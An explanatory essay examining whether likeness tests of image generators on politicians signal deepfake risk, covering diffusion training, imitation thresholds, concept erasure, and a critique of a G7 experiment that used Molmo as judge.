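# Whether an image generator's ability to depict public figures indicates deepfake risk

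## What a likeness test asks, and what would make it a risk signal

A text-to-image model, or generator, produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Many generators can draw well-known people from the name alone. Testers measure this ability with a likeness test, in which they enter a real person's name and score how recognisable that person is in the resulting pictures. Some researchers read a high score as a warning that people could use the generator to make deepfakes (realistic fabricated media about real people), especially political ones.

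Suppose a tester asks an image generator for a picture of Kishida Fumio, the former Prime Minister of Japan, and it returns a man in a dark suit at a lectern. The man may be unmistakably Kishida or an invented middle-aged man. Someone then has to decide what the result shows about deepfake risk, both for Kishida and for politicians generally.

Franchi, Nguyen Trong and colleagues (2024) proposed treating such results as a deepfake signal in *Towards Understanding and Quantifying Uncertainty for Text-to-Image Generation*. They mainly wanted to measure how uncertain a generator is about its prompt. As one application, they asked four generators for images of G7 leaders, had another model judge whether each leader was recognisable, and presented the exercise as "deepfake detection".

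That label is confusing, because detection usually means estimating whether a particular image or video is synthetic. A likeness test examines what a model can draw, possibly before anyone has made a fake with it. It doesn't help an editor decide whether to run a suspicious clip of a president.

### From noise and a name to a face

Most current generators are diffusion models, according to Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, a review of image generators and their misuse. Developers train such a model on captioned pictures to which they add random noise. In simplified notation, the noisy version of a picture x₀ at time t is

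xₜ = aₜx₀ + σₜε

where ε is random noise and the factors aₜ and σₜ set the balance between picture and noise. At t = 0 the picture is clean, and by t = 1 practically only noise remains. A neural network learns to estimate, for any noisy picture and its caption, which change to the pixels would make the picture more probable given that caption. To create something new, the software starts from pure noise and applies the network's estimates step by step, with the user's prompt in place of the caption. Many systems do this on a compressed version of the image, which saves computing power.

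The prompt guides the whole process. If the model learned a strong link between a name and a face from its training pictures, the name will guide the noise towards that face. If it didn't, the model will still produce a face. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), a study of which names generators have learned, found that models often invent a plausible face from the demographic cues in an unfamiliar name. Nothing in the picture shows that the face is invented. The same prompt also gives a different picture from each random starting point, so a single portrait is weak evidence because it may be a good or bad likeness by chance. Alper and colleagues therefore generated four pictures per name and averaged over them.

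What a tester can learn also depends on how the developer releases the model. A hosted model runs on the company's computers, so the company can block certain prompts, inspect the output or close an account. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the learned numbers that make up the network, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Wu and colleagues list Alibaba's Qwen-Image 3.0 Pro as a hosted service and its Qwen-Image 2.1 as an open-weight release. Users can run the open-weight model without the company's moderation or any other filter, though a licence and the law still apply to them. The International AI Safety Report 2026 concluded that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models, according to the summary in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026).

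### What counts as a deepfake

A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered media that shows a real person in a way that viewers could take as genuine. The European Union's AI Act defines the term more broadly. According to guidelines the European Commission (2026) published in July, the content must resemble an existing person, object, place, entity or event, and it must falsely appear to be authentic or truthful.

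The resemblance must be "appreciable", which the Commission takes to mean that the content is highly similar to its subject, but not necessarily identical. It recommends comparing them objectively by how far the content reproduces the subject's distinctive features, which is close to what a likeness test measures.

The Commission wants false appearance assessed as a whole, considering the degree of resemblance as well as the message, the setting in which people will see the content, and who those people are likely to be and what they expect. Content can qualify if it would mislead only part of the foreseeable audience, such as children or people who know little about AI. Whether the maker meant to deceive anyone is irrelevant. A high degree of photorealism makes an image more likely to qualify, but "photorealism alone is not determinative".

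The Commission's examples show that whether content counts as a deepfake depends heavily on these other factors. A generated video in which someone resembling a politician gives a speech to an audience is a deepfake, but a generated cartoon of an existing picture of a historical event is not. An altered image that puts a real politician into a clearly humorous scene to criticise his policies is still a deepfake, though the duty to label it is lighter. A generator might draw the politician's face equally well in all of these cases.

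The guidelines also extend "existing" to people and things that could plausibly exist. A realistic photograph of an invented minister can be a deepfake on that reading, and a generator that failed every likeness test could still produce one. The narrower sense, which requires a real person, is fairer to the likeness test because Franchi and colleagues were worried about pictures of prominent individuals, but even then resemblance is only part of what makes an image a deepfake.

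### Likeness, photorealism, availability and harm

Much of the confusion about these tests comes from running together four questions about a picture of a politician.

Likeness is whether the picture shows the named person, regardless of style, so a watercolour can be an excellent likeness. Researchers can measure it numerically. Alper and colleagues, for example, use face-recognition software to compare a real photograph with the pictures a generator makes from the person's name.

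Photorealism is whether a picture looks as if it came from a camera. A picture of a man at a lectern might look exactly like a press photograph and still depict no real person. A judge asked only whether the chancellor appears in a picture should accept a good oil painting of him, even though it would fool no one about what he did yesterday. A test that counts recognisable faces and ignores style will therefore count harmless portraits along with potential forgeries.

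Availability is whether a given product will make the picture for a given user. A company may block a politician's name even though the model can draw him well, or allow a name the model has never learned. When a tester uses a hosted product, the score reflects both the model and the company's rules, so it can drop because someone edited a filter, even if the model hasn't changed. With downloaded weights, the tester can examine the model on its own.

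A picture causes harm if it deceives or injures someone. Wu and colleagues argue that this depends on the action the picture prompts, the authority people attribute to the sender, how fast the picture spreads, and what checks people make before acting. One of their cases is a fabricated image of an explosion at the Pentagon, which circulated as breaking news in 2023. Its effect did not depend on a recognisable face, so a likeness test of whichever generator made it would not have revealed the danger.

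*Typology of Risks of Generative Text-to-Image Models* (Bird, Ungless and Kasirzadeh, 2023) sorts the literature into 22 types of risk and lists "likeness reproduction" separately from misleading content and from fraud and scams. It also distinguishes risks that researchers had only anticipated from those investigated empirically. For likeness reproduction, it cites an empirical study showing that generators copied images from their training data, but for fraud and scams it lists only anticipated risks. The field has moved on since 2023, but evidence that a model reproduces its training images still doesn't show that anyone has been deceived by the output.

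Likeness can matter even when nobody is deceived, because a person may object to a company's model being able to produce her face at all. Alper and colleagues have such cases in mind when they cite privacy, auditing and the evaluation of "unlearning" (attempts to remove something from a trained model) as reasons to test for memorised identities. For those purposes, the likeness score measures almost exactly what the tester wants to know. Anyone assessing deepfake risk has to infer it from the score, and that inference needs support.

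### Three requirements for a usable signal

An image generator's ability to depict public figures is a plausible sign of deepfake risk. A deepfake of a politician has to look like the politician, and a generator that can draw the face from the name alone saves the forger from having to supply it. All else being equal, that makes forgery easier. But all else may not be equal, so a likeness score has to meet three requirements before an assessor can rely on it as a signal of risk: accuracy, tracking and new information.

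**Accuracy** means that the score is high when the pictures show the named person and low when they do not. The judge that decides this may be a human panel, a vision-language model (which takes an image and a question and answers in text) or face-recognition software, and every mistake it makes affects the generator's score. If the judge cannot recognise a particular prime minister, the generator will seem unable to draw him. Alper and colleagues acknowledge that their own measure is a noisy proxy for whether a model has memorised an identity, because face recognition makes errors and the pictures vary from one attempt to the next.

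**Tracking** means that the score rises and falls with how easily someone could make a convincing fake of the person using that generator. "Easily" covers the time, skill, money and number of attempts needed with the least demanding method. A recognisable, photorealistic picture shows that the name alone was enough to get a believable portrait. Accounting for the least demanding method is the hard part, because a failure rules out only prompting by name, and many generators also accept a reference image, a photograph the user supplies of the person to be depicted.

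A likeness test can be accurate without tracking deepfake risk. In an invented case, a tester requests a hundred pictures of a fictional finance minister, Marta Ilven, from each of two generators. A panel of her colleagues, who never make a mistake, recognises her in 90 pictures from generator A and 4 from generator B. But A draws everyone in a glossy storybook style, accepts no photographs, and never produces anything a viewer would mistake for a news picture. Her name hardly appears in B's training data, but B accepts reference images. A user uploads her official portrait and within minutes has a believable photograph of her taking an envelope of cash in a car park. The scores correctly measure likeness from a name, but an assessor who used them to decide which generator needed tighter controls would choose A, even though B is the one that can produce a convincing deepfake of her.

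To find out whether likeness scores show how easy it is to make a deepfake, researchers would have to compare them with a separate measure of that ease. For instance, they could ask people to make convincing fakes of the same politicians with several generators and record how much effort each fake took. Testing more names and more pictures per name would make the likeness score more precise, but it would not replace this comparison.

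**New information** means that the score gives an assessor reason to change a judgement she could have made without it. She already knows who is famous, roughly how capable the generator is, whether its weights are public and whether it accepts photographs. Fame by itself predicts likeness to some extent. Alper and colleagues measured the fame of 1,269 public figures, from the very famous to the obscure, by their Wikipedia page views (on a logarithmic scale) and compared it with likeness in four generators. The correlations ranged from 0.36 to 0.53. Squared, they show that fame accounts for about 13 to 28 percent of the variation in likeness, depending on the generator.

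That leaves most of the variation unexplained. Some of it is measurement noise and some must reflect real differences in what the models learned, so a likeness test can reveal things about a generator that a list of famous people cannot. Those differences bear on deepfake risk only if they track it. How much a test can reveal also depends on whom the tester chooses. *NAMESAKES* deliberately covers people with a wide range of fame, while a list of G7 leaders contains only people who probably appeared many times in a large generator's training data. A tester would therefore learn very little from finding that such a generator can draw the American president, and more from finding that it cannot or that it can draw the mayor of a small town.

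## How a generator learns a named person's face

A generator can draw Angela Merkel from her name because its training set contained many photographs of her with that name in the caption. Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearn in Context*, give the standard training objective for diffusion models, which in simplified notation is to minimise the average of

‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t, τ(c))‖²

where ε is again the random noise in the picture xₜ, ε_θ is the network's estimate of it, and τ(c) is the caption c after a text encoder has turned it into numbers. Under heavy noise the picture may be little more than a pale smudge where a head could be, and the caption becomes the best clue to what belongs there. If thousands of captions containing "Angela Merkel" accompany the same face, the network makes smaller errors by steering the smudge towards that face.

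A name that occurs in five captions barely changes the weights, so the network generates a face from the name's demographic cues alone. Alper and colleagues show that "Jodie Foster" produces the actress, while the altered name "Jolie Fuster" produces somebody else. Unfamiliar names with similar demographic associations produce nearly the same average face.

### Counting the photographs behind a likeness

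Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Images Does It Take?*, estimated the "imitation threshold", the number of training pictures of a person a model needs before it can produce a recognisable likeness. They compared people who already differed in how often they appeared in the training data, because they estimate that repeatedly training the same model with different numbers of photographs of one person could cost about $10 million. They chose 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, and four models with public training sets.

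The researchers first counted each person's training pictures. Searching captions for a name was not enough, because only about 60% of the pictures found this way contained what the caption mentioned. For example, captions naming Mary Lee Pfeiffer, Tom Cruise's mother, sometimes accompany pictures without her. The researchers therefore collected up to ten reference photographs of each person, checked them by hand, and computed a face embedding for each photograph, a list of numbers designed to be similar for pictures of the same person. They counted a training picture if its cosine similarity to any reference (a measure of how closely two embeddings match, with a maximum of 1) was above 0.46. This cut-off is midway between the highest average similarity they found for two different people, 0.36, and the lowest average for photographs of the same person, 0.56.

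Next they generated 1,000 pictures of each person, using five prompts such as "Close-up headshot of X" and 200 random starting points for each prompt. The person's score was the average cosine similarity between these pictures and the ten training pictures that most resembled them. They used only ten so that the score would not penalize the model for leaving out some of a person's looks. For example, Samuel L. Jackson's photographs vary in age, hair and beard, but the model always drew him bald and middle-aged.

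Finally they lined people up from the fewest training pictures to the most and used a change-point algorithm to find where the average score jumped. In the simplest case, with a single jump, such an algorithm chooses the position k that minimises

Σ_{i≤k}(sᵢ − m₁)² + Σ_{i>k}(sᵢ − m₂)²

where sᵢ is the score of the i-th person in the line, and m₁ and m₂ are the average scores before and after the jump. Their algorithm can find several jumps, and they took the first as the threshold.

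| Model | Training set | Celebrities | Politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model | LAION-400M | 626 | 449 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | LAION-2B, English captions | 399 | 284 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | LAION-2B, English captions | 371 | 302 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | LAION-5B, all languages | 617 | 385 |

The table uses figures from the paper's December 2025 revision. An earlier version gave 364 and 234 for Stable Diffusion 1.1, and 527 and 369 for 2.1, and some of those numbers remain in the revised text. Each figure in the table is the mean of 1,000 estimates from random subsets of people. The standard errors are at most 5 pictures, but they measure only the precision of the mean. For Stable Diffusion 1.1, the paper also reports margins of 85 and 87 pictures, which appear to be the spread of the individual estimates and give a fairer idea of the uncertainty.

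Politicians have lower thresholds than celebrities in all four models. Verma and colleagues suggest this is because politicians appear alone more often. Among people with fewer than 1,000 training pictures, politicians had about twice as many single-person pictures as celebrities.

To check the scores against human judgement, the researchers asked 15 participants to rate 100 generated pictures of 40 celebrities from 1 to 5 for resemblance to real photographs. Half of the celebrities were above the threshold and half below. The Spearman correlation between the ratings and the scores, which measures how closely their rankings match, was 0.85. When the researchers counted a rating of 3 or more as a successful likeness, the ratings agreed with the threshold in 82.5% of cases, or 33 of the 40 celebrities.

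That is good agreement, though the participants rated no politicians and 3 out of 5 is a modest standard. The similarity scores are modest too. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, politicians above the threshold averaged 0.26, well below the same study's minimum of 0.46 for accepting that a training picture showed the right person. Above the threshold, a resemblance is noticeable, but a typical picture may still be a poor likeness.

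### Whether more photographs cause a better likeness

People with many training pictures also differ from people with few in other ways. For example, their portraits may be sharper or their captions more accurate. Interpreting the threshold as causal therefore requires some assumptions, and Verma and colleagues tested three of them.

The researchers assumed that people within a group are interchangeable, so that a politician with 300 pictures scores about the same as any other politician with 300. To test this, they compared people whose picture counts differed by less than ten. The average difference in score was 0.0007 for celebrities and 0.0023 for politicians. This is weaker support than it looks, because positive and negative differences cancel out in the average. Two politicians with equal counts could still score very differently, and the researchers say their thresholds apply to a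 group, not to any one member.

They also assumed that every picture of a person contributes equally. For five people, they drew 20 random sets of 400 photographs and fine-tuned a model on each set. The scores barely changed from set to set, with standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.03. But large random sets usually contain a similar mix of useful and useless pictures, so some pictures could still contribute far more than others.

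The assumption with the best evidence is that no hidden factor explains both the number of photographs and the likeness, because the researchers tested it by setting the number themselves. They took ten people who had become prominent after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained, including Javier Milei and Sébastien Lecornu, and trained the model further on between 50 and 800 photographs of each, mixed with random pictures to make 10,000 in total. The average score rose from 0.07 with 50 photographs to 0.16 with 100, 0.21 with 200, 0.26 with 250 and 0.34 with 800. Since 0.26 was also the average for politicians above the original threshold, the researchers concluded that about 250 photographs were enough, close to their estimate of 234 for that model.

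This makes it very likely that additional captioned photographs cause a better likeness. The agreement on the number is less impressive. The 234 comes from the older set of estimates, and the revised ones for the sister models 1.1 and 1.5 are 284 and 302. The photographs also made up very different shares of the training data. In the experiment, 250 photographs were one in 40 of the pictures, while 284 would be about one in eight million of the 2.3 billion in the original training set. The scores in the experiment also climbed gradually, with no sudden jump at 250, so the threshold is best read as approximate, and a person with 150 pictures may already have a partial likeness.

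### Aliases and group photographs

Some celebrities had high scores despite having few pictures. The actress Thandiwe Newton had only 172 pictures under that name, well below the threshold, but scored 0.26, while celebrities with similar counts scored 0.01 and 0.04. For much of her career she was known as Thandie Newton, and a search for that spelling found another 12,177 pictures. The text encoder gives the two spellings almost the same representation, with a cosine similarity of 0.96, so the model learned to associate her face with both spellings from photographs captioned with either. Verma and colleagues found that most celebrities with few pictures and high scores had a similar alias.

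Cacee Cobb appeared in 706 training pictures, but the model drew her badly. She was alone in only 6 of them, and a caption that names one person in a crowd doesn't show which face the name belongs to. Group photographs could explain about 20% of the cases where the model drew someone badly despite having many pictures of them. The researchers found no common cause for the rest.

The counts also leave out pictures whose captions do not name the person, and most pictures of famous people seem to fall into this group. Verma and colleagues looked for ten very famous people in 100,000 random training pictures. The captions named the person in only 6 of 120 matches, though some matches may be mistaken. They call the omission negligible because even for Abraham Lincoln, the worst case, it affected only 0.051% of the pictures. But that is a share of all the pictures sampled, and 51 of the 52 that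 matched his face did not name him. The thresholds therefore refer to photographs captioned with the person's name, which is reasonable for a test that prompts by name.

### What this means for new and local politicians

High office does not guarantee enough captioned photographs for a model to learn a person's face. In the English-language training set of Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5, Verma and colleagues counted 261,220 pictures of Barack Obama, 480 of Volodymyr Zelenskyy, 104 of Kaja Kallas, then Estonia's prime minister, and 9 of Gabriel Boric, who won Chile's presidential election in December 2021. Ron Huldai, the mayor of Tel Aviv since 1998, had 105. Zelenskyy's real total is probably higher, since English-language media spell his surname in several ways. With a threshold of around 300 pictures, these models should produce a good likeness of Obama but not of Boric.

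A low score for a newly elected leader may therefore mean only that the developer collected the training data before she became well known. The next version of the model may draw her easily. A local politician may never reach the threshold, especially if most photographs show her in a group or have captions in a language that the developer filtered out. A tester who compares scores across current office-holders is thus largely measuring how long and how widely they have been named in captions on the English-language web.

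All four models in the threshold study are old (the Stable Diffusion versions date from 2022), and Verma and colleagues do not claim that their numbers hold for larger models or training sets. Newer evidence is consistent with the study but provides no new thresholds. Alper and colleagues found that likeness rose with fame in four generators, which were versions of Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.1 released in 2023 and 2024. For the least famous tenth of their real people, a statistical test of the generated faces could not reliably distinguish real names from invented ones. Its AUC, the probability of ranking a real name above an invented one, was between 0.41 and 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing. Developers of the leading models do not fully disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot count the pictures and repeat the threshold study on those models.

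### Removing a face on purpose

A model may also fail to draw a famous politician because its developer left out pictures of certain people before training or deleted their names from captions. Deleting the names keeps the photographs but removes the link between name and face that a prompt depends on. Users have noticed that FLUX models draw celebrities relatively poorly, and some suspect rewritten captions or deleted names, but Alper and colleagues describe this as informal speculation. Filtering a whole training set is expensive and can miss material, according to Pham and colleagues. If most pictures of famous people carry no name, a search of the captions will not find them all.

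After training, filters on prompts and pictures leave the underlying ability in place, as Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, point out. The alternative is unlearning, also called concept erasure, which changes the model itself. One common method trains a new version of the network, with weights θ′, to minimise

‖ε_θ′(e) − ε_θ(a)‖² + ‖ε_θ′(p) − ε_θ(p)‖²

where e is a prompt naming the person to erase, a is a neutral replacement and p is a prompt that should still work as before. In *UnHype* (2026), the replacement for "Barack Obama" and "Bill Clinton" is "a man". The left-hand term pushes the new model to respond to "Barack Obama" as the old one responded to "a man", so that a famous name behaves like an unknown one. The right-hand term protects everything else. Farashah and colleagues change only the text encoder, training it until its representations of the original prompt and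 the replacement are hard to tell apart.

Researchers judge whether an erasure worked by running a likeness test, on which a lower score is better. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 150 prompts per erased celebrity, all for pictures of that person with another celebrity, for example at an event. Software trained to recognise celebrities then identifies the faces. The target accuracy is the share of pictures in which the software's top match is the erased person, and a separate score measures whether the other celebrity is still recognisable. The second score is needed because a model that had stopped drawing faces would also have a target accuracy of zero, the best possible result.

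Erasing one person from an image generator can also damage its pictures of other people, since all faces share much of their structure. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) compares a new method, CARE, with an earlier one, AdaVD, in erasing Bruce Lee. CARE reduced the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture fits a text, from 20.67 to 18.42. It also did less harm to pictures of Tom Cruise, with an FID (a statistical distance between two sets of pictures) of 5.89 instead of 13.11. For Melania Trump the improvement was smaller, from 5.08 to 4.37. Both scores measure identity only indirectly, and Verma and colleagues rejected them for their own study because neither reliably separates two similar faces. The drop of about two points in CLIP score therefore does not establish that viewers would no longer recognise Bruce Lee.

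Removal can also be incomplete. Pham and colleagues argue that methods aimed only at a name can leave the concept it refers to partly intact, so a low score is evidence only about the kinds of prompt the tester tried. Some generators work from a face embedding and do not need a name. *PIU* (2026) describes removing identities from such models as largely unexplored.

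## Using a vision-language model as judge: the experiment on G7 leaders

A tester who generates thousands of pictures of politicians needs a quick way to identify the person in each one. Franchi and colleagues used a vision-language model for this in their test of seven G7 leaders. Its answers are reasonably trustworthy for four of the leaders, but it did so poorly on real photographs of the other three that its answers for them are weak evidence about the generators.

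### Comparing a caption with the prompt

The experiment grew out of PUNC, a method for estimating how uncertain a generator is about a prompt. The generator produces a picture from the prompt, a vision-language model captions it, and software measures how closely the caption matches the prompt.

Franchi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from an ambiguous or vague prompt. For example, the misspelling "fis" might produce a fish or a fist. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the generator's lack of knowledge, for instance of a politician's face. To tell them apart, PUNC treats the prompt and the picture as sets of concepts and calculates

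recall = concepts in both / concepts in the prompt

precision = concepts in both / concepts in the picture

Suppose a prompt asks for Kishida, a suit and a lectern, and the caption mentions a man, a suit, a lectern and a flag. The caption includes two of the three requested concepts, so recall is 2/3. Two of the caption's four concepts were in the prompt, so precision is 1/2.

A generator that hasn't learned Kishida's face cannot draw him, so his name should be missing from the caption and recall should fall. The researchers therefore interpret low recall as a lack of knowledge. A vague prompt instead lowers precision, because the generator adds details that nobody requested.

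Software cannot count concepts directly, so PUNC substitutes standard measures of text similarity. ROUGE looks for matching words or sequences of words. BERTScore compares embeddings of the words, so it can also give credit for synonyms. Its version of recall is

(1/|R|) Σ_{r∈R} max_{c∈C} cos(r, c)

where R is the set of word embeddings from the prompt and C the set from the caption. For each word in the prompt, the software finds the most similar word in the caption, and then it averages those similarities.

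A concept can also be missing from the caption because the captioning model failed to recognise it. The researchers checked whether recall could separate ordinary prompts from descriptions of microscope images, which are rare in the generators' training data. The results depended heavily on the captioner, even though the generators and prompts stayed the same. With Molmo, an open-weight vision-language model, one ROUGE measure had an average AUC of 0.91 across four generators. With LLaVA-NeXT the AUC was 0.69, and with Llama 3.2 Vision it was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

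### Asking the judge a yes-or-no question

For the politicians, Franchi and colleagues replaced the caption with a yes-or-no question. They showed Molmo each generated picture and asked whether a particular politician was in it. With captions, a model might describe a perfect picture of Emmanuel Macron as "a man in a suit", and PUNC would then count the missing name against the generator. The question avoids this problem, but it also supplies the name, so Molmo can decide whether the man could pass for Macron without having to work out who he is.

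The test's result is the share of pictures for which Molmo answered "yes", which the paper calls accuracy. The test is not really an application of PUNC, because it does not compare texts or separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

The researchers created 100 prompts with the leaders' names and ran them through Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, PixArt-Σ and SDXS, a fast model that produces a picture in a single step. King Charles III represented the United Kingdom. The first seven columns below show the percentage of "yes" answers for each leader. The next two show the average printed in the paper and the average over all seven leaders, which the paper does not give for individual generators.

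| Generator | Trudeau | Charles | Kishida | Scholz | Macron | Biden | Meloni | Printed average | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 94 | 94 | 88 | 88 | 98 | 96 | 21 | 95.5 | 82.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 78 | 60 | 62 | 88 | 94 | 80 | 18 | 78 | 68.6 |
| SDXS | 80 | 40 | 70 | 82 | 94 | 76 | 28 | 72.5 | 67.1 |
| PixArt-Σ | 36 | 76 | 62 | 78 | 94 | 90 | 15 | 74 | 64.4 |

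The paper does not make clear whether it used 100 prompts per leader or 100 in total. Dividing 100 pictures among seven leaders would give about 14 each, too few to produce the reported rate of 98%, so each generator must have made more than 100 pictures. Every percentage outside Meloni's column is even. That would be very unlikely with 100 pictures per leader, but it is what 50 would produce, because each picture would count for two percentage points. With 50 pictures, a rate of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

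### The averages cover four leaders

The paper's table gives SDXL an average of 95.5, but that is the average for only four of the seven leaders, Trudeau, Charles, Macron and Biden. The average for all seven must be lower, because six of SDXL's seven figures are below 97 and one is 21. Averaging the figures for the same four leaders also gives exactly the printed averages for the other three generators. The overall average in the corner of the table, 70.71, covers all seven leaders, so it differs from the average of the four figures above it, which is 80.

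Leaving out Kishida, Scholz and Meloni may have been deliberate. Molmo had its lowest precision or recall on real photographs for these three, apart from a near tie in precision between Kishida and two of the other leaders. Excluding people whom the judge cannot recognise reliably would be sensible, but the paper doesn't mention doing so. A reader who compares 95.5 with the seven figures beside it will probably assume there was a mistake.

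The choice affects the ranking. PixArt-Σ is ahead of SDXS over four leaders (74 to 72.5) and behind it over seven (64.4 to 67.1). Neither difference means much, since with 50 pictures per leader, the margin of error for the seven-leader difference is about 6 points even if the judge never makes a mistake. SDXL's lead is more secure, at 14 points or more over every other generator on either average. The researchers also looked at the pictures and found that SDXL produced the best likenesses for most prompts.

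Franchi and colleagues presented the work at CVPR 2025, a leading computer-vision conference. Both politician tables, including the averages, are unchanged in the published supplement. Franchi and colleagues acknowledge there that PUNC's performance varies significantly with the choice of vision-language model, and they propose averaging the scores of three models. For PixArt-Σ, averaging raised the AUC on descriptions of textures from 0.84 to 0.91. The politician results still rely on Molmo alone.

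### How Molmo did on real photographs

Franchi and colleagues tested whether Molmo could recognise the leaders, using real photographs from the web of the leaders and of people who were not politicians. Recall and precision here describe the judge, not captions. Recall is the share of photographs of a leader for which Molmo answered "yes", and precision is the share of its "yes" answers that were correct.

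| Leader | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Charles | 100% | 100% |
| Trudeau | 100% | 88% |
| Biden | 100% | 83% |
| Macron | 100% | 82% |
| Scholz | 100% | 55% |
| Meloni | 73% | 61% |
| Kishida | 33% | 83% |

The paper mentions 20 images of the politicians, but 20 photographs per leader cannot produce a recall of 33% or 73%. Fifteen is the only number up to 20 that fits both, with Molmo recognising 5 photographs of Kishida and 11 of Meloni. In that case, the precision figures imply one false "yes" for Kishida, seven for Meloni and about twelve for Scholz, so the assessment of Molmo as a judge rests on small numbers.

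Kishida's results are the strangest. Molmo recognised him in five of his 15 real photographs, but it answered "yes" for 62% to 88% of the generated pictures, depending on the generator. If it behaved the same way on both kinds of picture, even a generator that drew Kishida perfectly every time should get a "yes" for only about 33% of its pictures. The small number of real photographs does not fully explain the gap, because five successes out of 15 are compatible with a true recall of up to about 62%, which only just reaches the lowest of the four generators' rates.

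The paper also contradicts itself about Kishida. One illustration presents him as a concept PixArt-Σ has not learned and supports this with a generated picture, but in the politician test, Molmo accepted 62% of PixArt-Σ's pictures as Kishida.

One possible explanation is that Molmo accepts any Japanese-looking man in a dark suit when the question suggests Kishida. It might have made few such mistakes on the real photographs because the people in them looked nothing like him. Alternatively, the generated portraits may be easier to recognise than ordinary press photographs, because generators tend to draw a person's most typical appearance, as Verma and colleagues found with Samuel L. Jackson. The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right, but someone who knows what Kishida looks like could tell by examining the pictures.

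### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If a judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on real and generated pictures, its results can be corrected. Let θ be the true share of generated pictures that show the leader. The judge will correctly answer "yes" for some of those pictures and wrongly answer "yes" for some of the others, so

observed rate = θ × recall + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

where specificity is the share of pictures of other people that the judge correctly rejects. Solving for θ gives

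θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for language models that grade other models' answers. The correction was developed in 1978 for imperfect medical tests.

The G7 paper reports precision but not specificity, which can't be calculated without the number of photographs of other people, a figure the paper omits. Suppose there were 100 photographs of Scholz and 100 of other people. Molmo's recall for Scholz was 100%, so it would have answered "yes" to all 100 photographs of him. Its precision was only 55%, so it would have answered "yes" about 182 times in total, and about 82 of those answers would have been wrong. It would therefore have rejected only about 18 of the 100 photographs of other people, a specificity of about 18%.

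Averaged over the four generators, Molmo answered "yes" for 84% of the pictures of Scholz. The corrected rate is

(0.84 + 0.18 − 1) / (1 + 0.18 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.18

or about 11%. Without rounding the specificity, it is 12%. On this assumption, a result that looked like a good likeness in five pictures out of six shrinks to about one in eight.

But the corrected rate depends heavily on this assumption. If there were twice as many photographs of other people as of Scholz, the same 82 mistakes would be out of 200, the specificity would be 59%, and the corrected rate would be 73%. With five times as many, the corrected rate would be 81%, close to the original figure. The following table applies the correction to all seven leaders. Of its figures, only the observed averages appear in the paper.

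| Leader | Observed "yes" rate | Corrected, equal numbers of photographs | Corrected, five times as many of other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | 67.5% | 68% | 68% |
| Trudeau | 72% | 68% | 71% |
| Biden | 85.5% | 82% | 85% |
| Macron | 95% | 94% | 95% |
| Scholz | 84% | 12% | 81% |
| Meloni | 20.5% | −99% | 18% |
| Kishida | 70.5% | 243% | 218% |

For the first four leaders, the correction changes the result by less than 5 points under either assumption. The conclusion that these generators can usually draw Macron and Biden is therefore well supported, provided that Molmo is about as accurate on generated pictures as on photographs.

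For Kishida, the corrected rate is above 100% however many photographs of other people there are, as long as Molmo answers "yes" more often for him than for other people. Meloni's rate is below zero if there are as many photographs of other people as of her, and becomes possible only if there are more than about 2.3 times as many. Impossible values like these mean that the photographs are too few, that the judge behaves differently on generated pictures, or both. Meloni's low raw figures may still reflect a real weakness of the generators, since she became prime minister only in October 2022, but this test cannot establish that.

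### Why a weak judge cannot be rescued by arithmetic

The denominator of the correction, recall + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that answers "yes" equally often whether or not the person is in the image. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a low J makes corrected results very unstable, because dividing by a small number magnifies errors.

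For Scholz, J is only 0.18, assuming equal numbers of photographs of him and of other people. With J this low, even the rounding of the published precision matters. The paper would print both 54.5% and 55.5% as about 55%, but the corrected rate is 3% with the first and 19% with the second. Sampling error is a far bigger problem. With 15 photographs of Scholz, 15 of other people and 50 generated pictures from each generator, the method Lee and colleagues recommend gives a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 100%.

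The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for the photographs and the pictures under test, although Lee and colleagues allow the share of true cases to differ. This assumption is doubtful here because the photographs of other people did not show politicians, while a generator that fails to draw Scholz may well produce another balding man in a suit in front of a German flag. Molmo would probably accept that man as Scholz more often than it would a random person from the web, so its specificity on failed likenesses could be even lower than on the photographs.

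Generators are harder to compare if the judge is more accurate on one generator's pictures than on another's. Fiedler found such differences when two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions and a third model marked the answers. One judge had a J of 0.18 on Gemma's answers and 0.53 on Qwen's. In the same case study, applying a single correction to both models could make the more accurate model appear clearly worse. The G7 test might have a similar problem, since SDXS's single-step pictures may differ in quality from SDXL's. A tester can find out only by measuring the judge's errors separately for each generator.

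### Faces, context and memory

Molmo is not the only model that recognises some people far better than others. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) describes a small trial in which InternVL3.5-14B, another open-weight model, had to name the person in a picture. It correctly named Barack Obama and Donald Trump in all four pictures of each, but it never recognised Lionel Messi, whom it twice called Cristiano Ronaldo. It recognised Ronaldo in only one of four attempts. A person's fame therefore does not guarantee that a model used as a judge will recognise them.

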